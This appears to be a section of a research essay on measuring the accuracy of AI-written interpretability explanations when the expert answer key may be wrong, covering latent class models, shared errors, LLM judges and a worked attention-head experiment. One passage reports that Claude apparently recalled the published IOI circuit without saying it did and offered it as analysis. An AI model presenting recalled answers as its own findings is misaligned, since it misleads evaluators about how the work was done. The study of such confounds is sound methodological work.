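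| Round | Experts' sensitivity and specificity | System's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.86 and 0.87 | 0.82 and 0.91 |
| After two rounds | 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.86 and 0.94 |
| Final values | 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.95 |

Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". After two rounds, the experts' estimated sensitivity is still higher than the system's, so an evaluator who stopped there would rank them wrongly. Starting with guesses worse than chance would lead to the same solution with the two classes swapped.

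The expectation step also estimates the probability that each disputed claim is true. When only the system labels a claim true, the claim is true in 77% of cases in Set A (57 of 74) but only 36% in Set B (19 of 53). True claims are rarer in Set B, so a lone "true" label is more often wrong there. The evaluator can send the most uncertain claims to an arbiter, as long as the arbiter also checks a random sample.

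According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene's model is still widely used to combine the answers of paid online raters. It has a known weakness with small amounts of data. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that EM often estimates an error rate of exactly 0 or 1, and did so in Dawid and Skene's own paper. An estimate of 0 is probably too low, even for a rater who made no detectable mistakes in 20 claims.

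### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis avoids such extreme estimates by starting with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown. It then produces a range of values that fit both the prior and the data. Kadane describes a way of doing this that resembles EM but uses random draws:

1. For each pattern of answers, draw at random how many of its cases are positive, using the current probabilities.
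2. Treating those draws as the truth, draw new sensitivities and specificities from the values that are plausible given the counts and the prior.
3. Recalculate the share of positive cases.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability for each pattern, and start again.

After thousands of rounds, the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each error rate is. Kadane applied this method to 3,551 people who each took four chlamydia tests. The estimated sensitivity of culture was 95% (interval 92% to 97%), compared with 81% for one of the DNA tests. This contradicts the usual view that culture misses many infections, but the estimate depends on Kadane's assumption about which tests share mistakes.

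The prior can also supply information that the data lack. For example, de Bronsvoort and colleagues used published results to set a prior for one test's sensitivity, with a mean of 95% and about the weight of 21 earlier observations. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that with enough prior information, a Bayesian model can give an answer even when there are more unknowns than free counts.

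Evaluators should treat such answers with caution. With two raters and only Set A, the software would return an estimate, but the data could not show whether the system or the experts were better, so that conclusion would depend on the prior. An evaluator who put a strong prior on the experts' accuracy would get that belief back as the result.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels of two language models that classified code comments. Labels from two classifiers are not enough to determine their error rates, so the study added outside information by taking starting values from 400 human labels and using priors that favored accurate classifiers. The estimates therefore depend on the human labels being correct.

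When the results depend on the priors, the evaluator should show how much. Otero-Abad and colleagues changed the prior for one error rate at a time, from "above 90%" down to "above 10%", and compared the results. If the system outperforms the experts only under some reasonable priors, the data are not enough to determine which is better.

### How many claims it takes

Estimating error rates without knowing the truth takes a lot of data. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, planned a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle. If they knew which animals were infected, 353 infected animals would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 points. With the two-population method, they would need about 50,000 animals.

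That comparison overstates the problem for claims about a model. Only 5% to 20% of the unvaccinated cattle in the simulations were infected, and the researchers also had to estimate separate error rates for vaccinated animals. Sets A and B have many more true claims and differ by 40 points in their share of them. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the system's sensitivity in the running example, from standard large-sample formulas:

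| Design | Margin for the system's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Two raters, Sets A and B (2,000 claims) | ±4.8 points |
| The same, but with 500 true claims in Set B instead of 200 | ±13.5 points |
| Three raters, Set A only (1,000 claims) | ±2.3 points |
| An arbiter that is never wrong, Sets A and B | ±1.5 points |

The sets need to differ clearly in their share of true claims. In the second row, where the shares are 60% and 50%, the evaluator learns very little from 2,000 claims. Adding an independent third rater helps far more than adding a second set of claims.

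Even in the first row, 2,000 claims are too few to show that the system has higher sensitivity than the experts (a lead of 5 points, give or take 6), though they do show that it has higher specificity (10 points, give or take 4). A reliable arbiter could measure the system's sensitivity just as precisely by checking about 200 random claims. Latent class analysis is therefore most useful when no such arbiter exists, or when claims and verdicts cost almost nothing.

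The two approaches can also be combined. Rydevik and colleagues recommend running a small pilot study on animals whose infection status is known, then using the results as priors for a larger main study on animals whose status is unknown. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals, though the benefit shrank as the main study grew.

Haklay and colleagues' answer key of 143 components is small by these standards. With one claim per component, split evenly between two sets like A and B, the margin for the system's sensitivity would be about 18 points either way. Three independent raters would reduce it to about 6 points.

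Both figures are optimistic, because the experts did not judge the 143 components separately. They sorted the components into 25 groups, and one label covers 40 heads, so a single mistake could make 40 entries wrong. Writing eight claims about each component would bring the total to 1,144, but claims about the same head are likely to be right or wrong together. The published analyses also mainly state what the experts believe is true. Fitting a latent class model would require their verdicts on false claims as well.

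No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to interpretability findings. Oikarinen and colleagues come closest, but they measured their raters' error rate against known labels, whereas a latent class model would estimate it from the ratings alone. Their trial would be a good test of such a model, because an evaluator could compare the model's estimate with the measured rate of 13%.

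### Asking one language model many times

An evaluator short of raters might ask the same language model for several verdicts on each claim and treat them as if they came from separate raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on the task a judge performs here, deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer. They gave 250 items to seven models with three different prompts and collected ten verdicts for each combination of item, model and prompt, 52,500 in total.

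The repeated verdicts were far from independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, then $n$ verdicts contain as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1.25. On the 150 easier items, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

An ordinary latent class model treats this consistency as accuracy, so if a judge makes the same mistake ten times in a row, the model estimates that the judge is right. Zhang and Martinez compared the model's estimates with human labels in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two levels of difficulty). In all 42, the model's 95% interval for how often the judge accepts a wrong answer excluded the value from the human labels, and the model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, typically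 by 31 percentage points.

Their solution, a *beta-binomial* model, lets the judge's probability of answering "yes" vary from item to item. This adds one unknown, the correlation, and raises the minimum from three verdicts per item to five. On the easier items, its intervals for the same error rate contained the right value in 90% of settings. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, often too wide to show much more than that the judge was imperfect.

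The new model does not fully solve the problem either. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 and ten verdicts per item, it underestimated a total error rate of 25 points by 10 points. A correlation that high is realistic, since six of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7 on the easier items with the standard prompt.

The method's accuracy depends mostly on the judge's Youden's index. On average, the estimated share of correct answers was off by about 3 points when the index was above 0.8 and by 34 points when it was below 0.2. In seven settings where the judge did not see the reference answer, it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. This violated the latent class model's assumption that the judge accepts right answers more often, so the model ranked the items worse than chance.

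When the judge did better than chance, human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 points to 3. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labeled items to have about the same share of correct answers as the whole set. The labels did not improve the model's classification of individual answers. An evaluator needs a better judge or a different kind of check to improve that.

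### Ranking systems with judges of unknown quality

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which system is best, which requires much less information. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge marks each answer as right or wrong, does better than chance, and has the same error rates for every system, then its scores rank the systems correctly given enough questions, even if the error rates are unknown.

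The share of answers that a judge accepts equals its false acceptance rate plus its Youden's index times the system's real accuracy. If the index is positive and the same for every system, a more accurate system always gets a higher score. Systems with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% would score 72%, 78% and 84% with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.70. A worse judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60, would give them 68%, 72% and 76%, which keeps them in the same order.

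Even if a judge treats its own answers differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four systems, as long as the judge treats all other systems consistently.

With three or more score levels, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a judge grades 100 explanations from each of two systems, giving 1 point for incorrect, 2 for partially correct and 3 for correct. The table compares the case where the judge is always right with the case where it wrongly marks a quarter of the partially correct explanations as incorrect.

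| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from the judge (incorrect, partial, correct) | 20, 60, 20 | 30, 36, 34 |
| Average if the judge is always right | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Real quality if the judge is too harsh on partial answers | 0, 80, 20 | 18, 48, 34 |
| Average in that case | 2.20 | 2.16 |

System Y is better if the judge is always right, and System X is better if the judge is too harsh. The marks are identical in both cases, so grading more explanations would not show which system is better. A harsh judge grading on two levels lowers the scores without changing their order, but on three levels its mistakes lower some systems' scores more than others, depending on how many partially correct answers each one gives. This is a good reason to split explanations into true-or-false claims instead of grading them on three levels, as Khan and colleagues did.

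Two levels help only if the judge is equally accurate for every system, and in Fiedler's comparison it was not. Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model that lets the judge's behavior differ between systems, and check whether the ranking changes as they allow larger differences.

On three of the five benchmarks tested, the ranking hardly changed. The correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH. MMLU Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with right-or-wrong answers, so two-level scoring did not keep its ranking stable.

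The model's main benefit was more accurate uncertainty estimates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its 95% intervals contained a system's real rank 89% of the time. Intervals that accounted only for the random choice of questions, and treated the judges' scores as correct, did so 56% of the time. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 74% and 37%. The model's rankings were not always better. On GPQA, averaging the judges' scores matched the real order slightly more closely (a correlation of 0.922 against 0.916).

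## When the system and the reference make the same mistakes

If an AI system and the experts both call a false claim true, their shared error looks the same as correct agreement. This is the main threat to all the methods described so far. The correction formulas assume that such shared errors happen only by chance. Discrepant resolution never re-checks them, and adding checks to a composite reference does not help if the checks are wrong about the same claims. Latent class analysis doesn't rely on any single rater, but it is also vulnerable because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

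### A system that copies the experts

Suppose an evaluator applies latent class analysis to the experts' answers and those of a system that copies all of them. The experts and the system both call 600 claims true and 400 false in Set A of the running example, and 300 true and 700 false in Set B.

Because the model attributes all agreement beyond chance to the truth, it estimates 100% sensitivity and specificity for both the system and the reference, instead of the actual 90% and 85%. It also estimates that 300 claims in Set B are true, when only 200 are.

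Adding an independent third rater does not solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator adds the second check from earlier, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On Set A, the model still estimates that the experts and the copy are perfect, and it underestimates the check's sensitivity at 72.5% and its specificity at 83.8%, because it counts every case where the check correctly contradicts the experts as a mistake by the check.

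### When only some mistakes are shared

Most systems will share only some of the experts' mistakes. In the next table, only the overlap between their mistakes changes. The system's real sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and the experts' are 90% and 85%. The estimates come from the two-set method, which assumes independent errors.

| Share of the system's mistakes that the experts also made | Agreement rate in Set A | Estimated sensitivity and specificity of the system | Estimated sensitivity and specificity of the experts |
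|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 14% (independent errors) | 84.2% | 95.0% and 95.0% | 90.0% and 85.0% |
| 50% | 88.0% | 97.6% and 97.3% | 92.2% and 86.9% |
| 100% | 93.0% | 100.7% and 100.3% | 94.7% and 89.4% |

Shared errors make both raters look better than they are. In the last row, the evaluator could at least tell from the impossible values that something is wrong. The estimates in the second row reproduce every count in both sets exactly, so the evaluator would see no sign of a problem.

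### Models that allow for shared errors

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe two ways to include shared errors in the model. The first adds a covariance, $c$, which measures how much more often two raters give the same answer than they would if their errors were independent. For a true claim,

$$P(\text{both say true}) = \mathrm{Se}_R\,\mathrm{Se} + c$$

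$$P(\text{both say false}) = (1-\mathrm{Se}_R)(1-\mathrm{Se}) + c$$

The probability of each of the two possible disagreements falls by $c$. If $c$ is zero, the errors are independent. The largest possible value of $c$ is the lower of the two sensitivities minus their product. In the running example this is 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.045, and at that value the experts miss every true claim that the system misses. False claims have their own covariance, which works the same way but with specificities in place of sensitivities.

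In the 50% row of the table, the real covariances are 0.020 for true claims and 0.0175 for false ones. If the evaluator enters these values, the model correctly estimates the system at 95% on both measures. If the evaluator enters zero for both, the estimates rise to 97.6% and 97.3%. Both pairs of values fit the counts perfectly, so the evaluator cannot tell from the counts which pair is right.

Each pair of raters adds two unknown covariances. Dendukuri and Joseph say that classical methods need at least four tests to estimate all the unknowns. They use Bayesian priors when there are fewer tests, but the priors then influence the answer no matter how many cases there are.

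In one study, researchers tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for an intestinal worm. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. Either figure could be the real infection rate, depending on which test is wrong. Allowing for errors that the tests share adds to this uncertainty, so the intervals are usually wider unless the analyst already knows how strongly the tests are correlated.

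The second approach is a *random-effects* model, which assumes that some cases are easier than others for every rater. Each case has an unknown ease, $i$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a true claim, the probability that a rater says "true" is

$$\Phi(a + b\,i)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, $a$ sets the rater's general sensitivity, and $b$ sets how much the ease of the claim matters. If $b$ is zero for every rater, their errors are independent. This model suits explanations of attention heads fairly well, because a head's attention pattern could mislead both an expert and an agent.

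### How well these models work

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) tested random-effects models on 1,000 simulated datasets for each pattern of shared errors. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, with results from four similar blood tests and a culture whose errors were independent of the blood tests' errors.

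In one pattern, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. The table shows how often each model's 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Model | Culture's specificity | Blood tests' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Treats culture as perfect | 0% | 89% |
| Assumes independent errors | 8% | 80% |
| Allows shared errors among infected people | 97% | 96% |

Ignoring the shared errors distorted the estimate for culture the most, although culture was the one test that did not share them. When culture alone detected an infection, the model tended to count the result as a false positive. An evaluator using three language models trained on the same papers and one independent experiment could likewise wrongly judge the experiment unreliable.

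Treating culture as perfect was worse still, lowering the estimated specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. Allowing for shared errors among infected people did almost no harm when there were no such errors, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for them even when researchers are unsure they exist.

That advice is sound, but the simulation was a favorable case. The researchers generated the shared errors with the same kind of random effect that their models assumed, and they knew which four tests shared them. An evaluator would have to guess which tests share errors and what form those errors take.

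Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that a model's estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if it assumes the wrong form of dependence. They also showed that, with few tests, the usual measures of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

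Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests given to 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated sensitivity of culture depended on which errors the model assumed were shared. It was 61% if all errors were independent, 60% if the blood tests shared errors only among infected patients, 74% if they shared errors only among uninfected patients, and 67% if they shared errors in both groups. The model with shared errors in both groups fitted best, but the other two models with shared errors fitted almost as well.

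The best remedy is to establish the truth for some cases. Albert and Dodd studied this in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, doing so for even a small percentage of cases made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between raters. For explanations, this means checking a random sample of claims with a reliable arbiter whose errors are unrelated to the other raters' errors.

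### What the two classes mean

A latent class model only sorts claims into two groups, so if the raters share mistakes, the groups partly reflect those mistakes.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, demonstrated this with three hearing tests given to 666 people whose real hearing status was known. They fitted the model without using that information, then compared its estimates with the real values:

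| Test | Real sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | Real specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 84.1% | 59.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% |

All three tests were positive for 207 people. The model gave each of them a 99% probability of impaired hearing, but only 63% had it. It gave the 162 people who were negative on all three tests a 1% probability, but 23% had impaired hearing. A majority vote of the tests also did poorly, labeling 42% of the people with normal hearing as impaired and missing 30% of those with impaired hearing.

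Pepe and Janes caution strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests, because three tests leave no spare counts for checking whether errors are independent. They expect similar problems with more tests, because some of the assumptions will still be untestable.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) explains why these models tend to overstate raters' accuracy. Building on a result by Uebersax, it shows that under widely applicable conditions, the model's two groups are in effect the ones that make the raters' error rates as low as possible, so the real error rates can only be the same or higher.

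One of Spencer's examples comes from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked in three ways whether the graduates had ever received a low or failing grade, then checked the university's records. About 26% of those with a D or F denied it when asked directly, but the model put that share at only 2%. Many of those who denied it presumably gave the same false answer more than once, and the model counted their consistent answers as correct.

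In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes conclude that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence between tests, which requires a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how each test produces its result. For claims about a model, the evaluator defines what counts as correct by fixing a test and pass mark in advance. The evaluator also needs to find out which papers, prompts and experiments led to each rater's answers.

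### Comparing two systems

Shared errors can also put two systems in the wrong order. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn that an imperfect reference can bias comparisons between tests as well as the figures for each test. For true-or-false claims, a short formula shows when this happens. Let $r$ be the experts' accuracy, $a$ the system's accuracy and $h$ the share of the system's mistakes that the experts also made. Then

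$$\text{agreement rate} = r - (1-2h)(1-a)$$

Suppose the experts are right on 88% of claims and share 30% of each system's mistakes. A system with 95% accuracy then scores 86%, and one with 90% accuracy scores 84%. The systems are ranked correctly, but the gap between them is two points instead of five.

Now suppose the experts made 60% of the weaker system's mistakes, while the better system's errors are independent of theirs. The weaker system scores 90% and the better one scores 84.2%. Comparisons therefore go badly wrong mainly when one system shares many more errors with the reference than the other does. They can also fail when both systems share a large fraction of their errors with it. If the experts made half of every system's mistakes, all systems score 88%. If that share is above half, less accurate systems score higher.

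In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) found a similar cancellation in survey answers. Six language models from four families answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. The six models had 58% of the variance in their errors in common. About two-thirds of this common part was the same in every country, so that portion cancelled out in comparisons between countries.

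Disagreement among the models could not reveal the common part of their error. Zerhoudi estimated it from the real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' answers for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the models disagreed exactly as much as before. Predicting public opinion is very different from explaining attention heads, so the 58% may not apply there. But the study shows that models from different companies can agree and still be wrong, which matters to anyone using a panel of language models as judges.

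### Where AI systems get the experts' mistakes

The most direct source of shared mistakes is the published answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss. While analyzing the heads, Claude never mentioned recognizing the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and they did not match the published explanations perfectly, even though Claude knew those. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude did not say it knew the published findings, but it could guess a similar algorithm without running an experiment.

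Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude relied on its memory or on the experiments. They shuffled the experimental results, for example by reassigning the logit lens probabilities to random tokens, and mixed the shuffled results with the real ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

They ran the agent and the one-shot version on the IOI task with $\alpha$ at 0 and at steps from 0.5 to 1, three times each. Accuracy hardly fell up to $\alpha = 0.7$, but it fell substantially for both versions above that.

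The fall shows that Claude was not simply reciting the published circuit, since its memory was the same at every noise level. The flat part is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern despite the noise. The second is plausible because a real pattern recurs across prompts and random noise usually does not. Claude could also have done both, recalling an answer and then finding weak evidence that seemed to confirm it.

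A stronger test would swap the results of two heads that have different published roles. Claude's descriptions would match the swapped results if it relied on the evidence, but it would still give each head the role published for that head's number if it relied on memory.

The judge may also have memorized the published circuit, in which case it could match a vague explanation to the right expert description by using details that the explanation does not contain. Using a judge from a different company than the system, as Haklay and colleagues did, does not prevent this if both models were trained on the same papers.

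A system may also share the reference's mistakes because it was trained on the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI classifier. The classifier was trained on other X-rays from the same public collection. When the students' answers were scored against the collection's labels, their accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

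A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the original labels. They could not clearly classify 23 of the 50. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

The data do not support the idea that the classifier and the original labels shared mistakes. The classifier agreed with the original label on 61% of the images where the new panel disagreed with it, and on 82% of the rest. Most of the change came from leaving out the 23 unclear images, where the AI had seemed most helpful. The three new readers also agreed poorly with one another before they discussed the images, so their grades are not clearly better than the old ones. A system's score can therefore fall under a new reference for reasons other than shared errors.

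### Counting repeated mistakes

A more direct way to detect shared errors is to collect reference answers known to be wrong and count how often the system repeats them. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) did this for speech recognition in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. They tested 11 models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts contain many errors. For example, the transcripts often leave out "thank you" at the start of a speech.

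To find the errors, the researchers ran four accurate models and looked for places where all four contradicted the transcript in the same way. This gave 1,113 corrections. People had also checked part of the data, and their corrections included 93% of the ones this method found in that part.

The six best-scoring models on VoxPopuli repeated 18% to 30% of the transcript errors. All the models with clearly worse scores repeated 10% or less. Many of the high-scoring models repeated the errors less often when a generic synthetic voice read the same words. They could evidently transcribe the words correctly, but something about the original recordings led them to reproduce the transcript's errors.

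It is unclear how the models learned to repeat transcript errors. In a widely used version of the dataset, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models did not repeat errors more often for those speakers. The list of transcript errors may also lack the mistakes that models share most, because it excludes any error that even one of the four models used to find errors repeated.

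For explanations, the evaluator needs a set of claims that the experts got wrong, and should compare the system's error rate on these with its error rate on claims the experts got right. If the errors are independent, the two rates should be about the same. These are the rates for Set A:

| System | Real accuracy | Wrong where the experts are wrong | Wrong where the experts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
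| Independent errors | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Experts share half of its mistakes | 95% | 21% | 3% |
| Experts share all of its mistakes | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Copy of the experts | 88% | 100% | 0% |

Even a small set of known errors in the reference answers can help show whether a system shares the experts' mistakes. If there are 30 known errors, a system with 95% accuracy and independent errors would repeat five or more of them less than 2% of the time. A system would repeat that many about 78% of the time if the experts also made half of its mistakes.

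The repeat rate can also correct the system's score. If $q$ is the share of the experts' mistakes that the system repeats, then for true-or-false claims

$$\text{real accuracy} = \text{agreement rate} + (\text{experts' error rate}) \times (1-2q)$$

For the system in the second row, this gives 88% + 12% × (1 − 2 × 0.208) = 95%. For the copy, it gives 100% − 12% = 88%. The formula works for any proportion of shared errors, but the evaluator needs to know the experts' error rate, and the known errors must be representative of all the experts' errors. With only 30 known errors, the uncertainty in $q$ alone gives the second system's corrected accuracy a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

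The evaluator must also find the errors without using the system under test. If the evaluator finds an error because the system disagreed with the experts, the system cannot have repeated it. Lebryk and colleagues used four models to find errors, so they scored each model only on errors that the other three had identified. For the same reason, an evaluator cannot use the doubtful "value fetcher" labels to measure how often the agent or the one-shot version repeats the experts' mistakes, but could use them to test an unrelated system after confirming that the labels are wrong.

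## Testing explanations on the model itself and on planted behaviors

Most of the remedies so far need an arbiter for at least some claims. If the system disagrees with the experts because it is now more accurate than they are, there may be no better expert to act as arbiter. Medical researchers have the same difficulty whenever a new test might be better than the best existing one.

### The fair umpire

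Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest looking at the consequences for patients instead of estimating accuracy. They concentrate on patients for whom the new test and the current reference standard disagree, and settle those cases with a "fair umpire", which is further evidence that favors neither test and separates sick people from healthy ones, though not perfectly. It can be another test result, a known cause of the disease, the patient's prognosis or the response to treatment.

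For example, suppose two tests for a bacterial infection disagree about 200 patients, and doctors give all of them an antibiotic. If the patients who were positive only on the new test improve much more often than those who were positive only on the old one, the new test is probably better. Recovery is an imperfect sign of infection, because some uninfected patients will feel better anyway and some infections will resist the drug. It still allows a fair comparison if these errors are unrelated to either test's errors.

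The running example of 1,000 claims shows why fairness matters more than accuracy. The system and the experts disagree on 158 claims, and the system is right on 114 of them. Suppose an umpire is right only 75% of the time, whichever side is right. It will support the system on about 0.75 × 114 + 0.25 × 44 = 96.5 claims and the experts on 61.5, so it still picks the better side. In general, if the umpire's accuracy is $u$ and the system is right on a share $s$ of the disagreements, then

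$$\text{share of verdicts for the system} = (1-u) + (2u-1)\,s$$

For any $u$ above one half, this is more than half exactly when $s$ is.

Suppose another umpire repeats 60% of the experts' mistakes but is right about 90% of the claims the experts got right. Its accuracy over all 1,000 claims is 84%, better than 75%. But it would pick the wrong side, because it would support the experts on 108 disagreements and the system on only 50.

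Checking only the disagreements is enough for this purpose, although it distorts a system's score. When the system and the experts agree on a true-or-false claim, they are both right or both wrong, so agreements cannot affect the gap between their accuracies. Here the gap is (114 − 44)/1,000, or 7 percentage points. To find out whether the two accuracies are 95% and 88% or, say, 75% and 68%, the arbiter also has to check a sample of the agreements.

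Medicine has no standard procedure for replacing a reference standard. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described a method for establishing a new one. Six of the 13 set up a reference standard for a specific condition, and five of those used a composite.

### One disputed claim, worked through

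An explanation of a neural network can be tested against what the network does on new inputs, or after someone changes one of its components, much as a doctor's judgment can be tested against whether the patient recovers. Researchers can run the same network with and without the change as often as they like, which doctors can't do with a patient. But the test can still be biased toward the experts' answer. If they based a label on attention patterns for certain prompts, the same patterns on similar prompts will tend to support that label even if it is wrong.

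The experts and the agent disagreed about whether head (9,9) of GPT-2 small passes on the recipient's name or structural information. The agent ruled out the name because swapping in the head's output from another prompt did not transfer the name.

Haklay and colleagues had told the agent in written instructions that a swap with no effect can mean either that the head has no influence on the answer or that its output contains the same relevant information for both prompts. The evaluator should therefore choose prompts for which the rival explanations predict different changes, with as few explanations as possible predicting no change.

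For example, the original prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the donor prompt "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice gave a ball to". The recipient in the original is Mary, the first person named, while the recipient in the donor is Tom, the second person named. The evaluator replaces the head's output at the final "to" in the original with its output from the donor.

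| What the head's output carries | Predicted result of the swap |
|---|---|
| The recipient's name (the experts' view) | "Tom" becomes more likely |
| The recipient's place in the order of names | "John" becomes more likely, as the second person named |
| Only the fact that the recipient is the person not acting | "Mary" stays about as likely as before |

"Structural information" could refer to either of the last two rows, so the evaluator has to work out which one the agent meant before running the test.

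Two controls test whether the experiment works. Swapping in the head's output from another prompt where Mary is the recipient, in the same position, should change almost nothing. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the final "to", after the last layer, must give exactly the donor's prediction, or there is a bug in the code.

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 pairs of prompts, having decided that a claim passes if its predicted change occurs in at least half of them. The donor's name becomes more likely in 45% of pairs, the name in the donor's position in 5%, and nothing much changes in the rest. There are several possible reasons for such a mixed result:

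- *Too few pairs.* The margin of error on the 45% is about 7 points, so the real share could be above one half.
- *Other heads compensate.* The answer key lists (9,6) and (10,0) as name movers too, and two "negative" name movers that work against them. The evaluator can swap (9,6) and (10,0) together, then swap all three name movers, and see what adding (9,9) changes.
- *The head works differently in different sentences.* The evaluator can sort the pairs by sentence type. If the name transfers in only one type, the claim needs a condition, and the narrower claim needs a test on new pairs, because a pattern found by sorting may be due to chance.

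If none of these explains the result, the claim belongs in the "undecided" row. Even if the experts' claim failed, that would not make the agent's claim true, because in this example the agent's prediction about position failed far more clearly.

### Swapping heads with each other

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchange two sets of weights separately. The KQ weights (key and query) determine which tokens a head attends to, and the OV weights (output and value) determine what information it passes on. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

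$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero if they do not change.

The researchers ran the swaps on 40 examples per task and used the distances to judge how well a grouping fits the heads. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

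$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with distances of 0.10 and 0.15 scores 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads in each circuit.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent: average, best run | One-shot: average, best run | Correlation with expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
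| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03, 0.12 | −0.08, 0.21 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13, −0.09 | −0.09, −0.08 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups did far better than random groups on every task, and at least as well as the average run of either AI system. The agent's best run beat the experts on three tasks, but picking the best of 15 runs favors lucky runs. The acronym circuit also has only eight heads, so its scores are especially noisy.

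On box tracking, the experts' groups scored much higher than any run of either system, even though the circuit's "value fetcher" labels are doubtful. The systems may have been right that some heads do not fit the label but still have grouped the heads badly overall. The score is also an average over 64 heads, so it can be high even if a few are in the wrong group.

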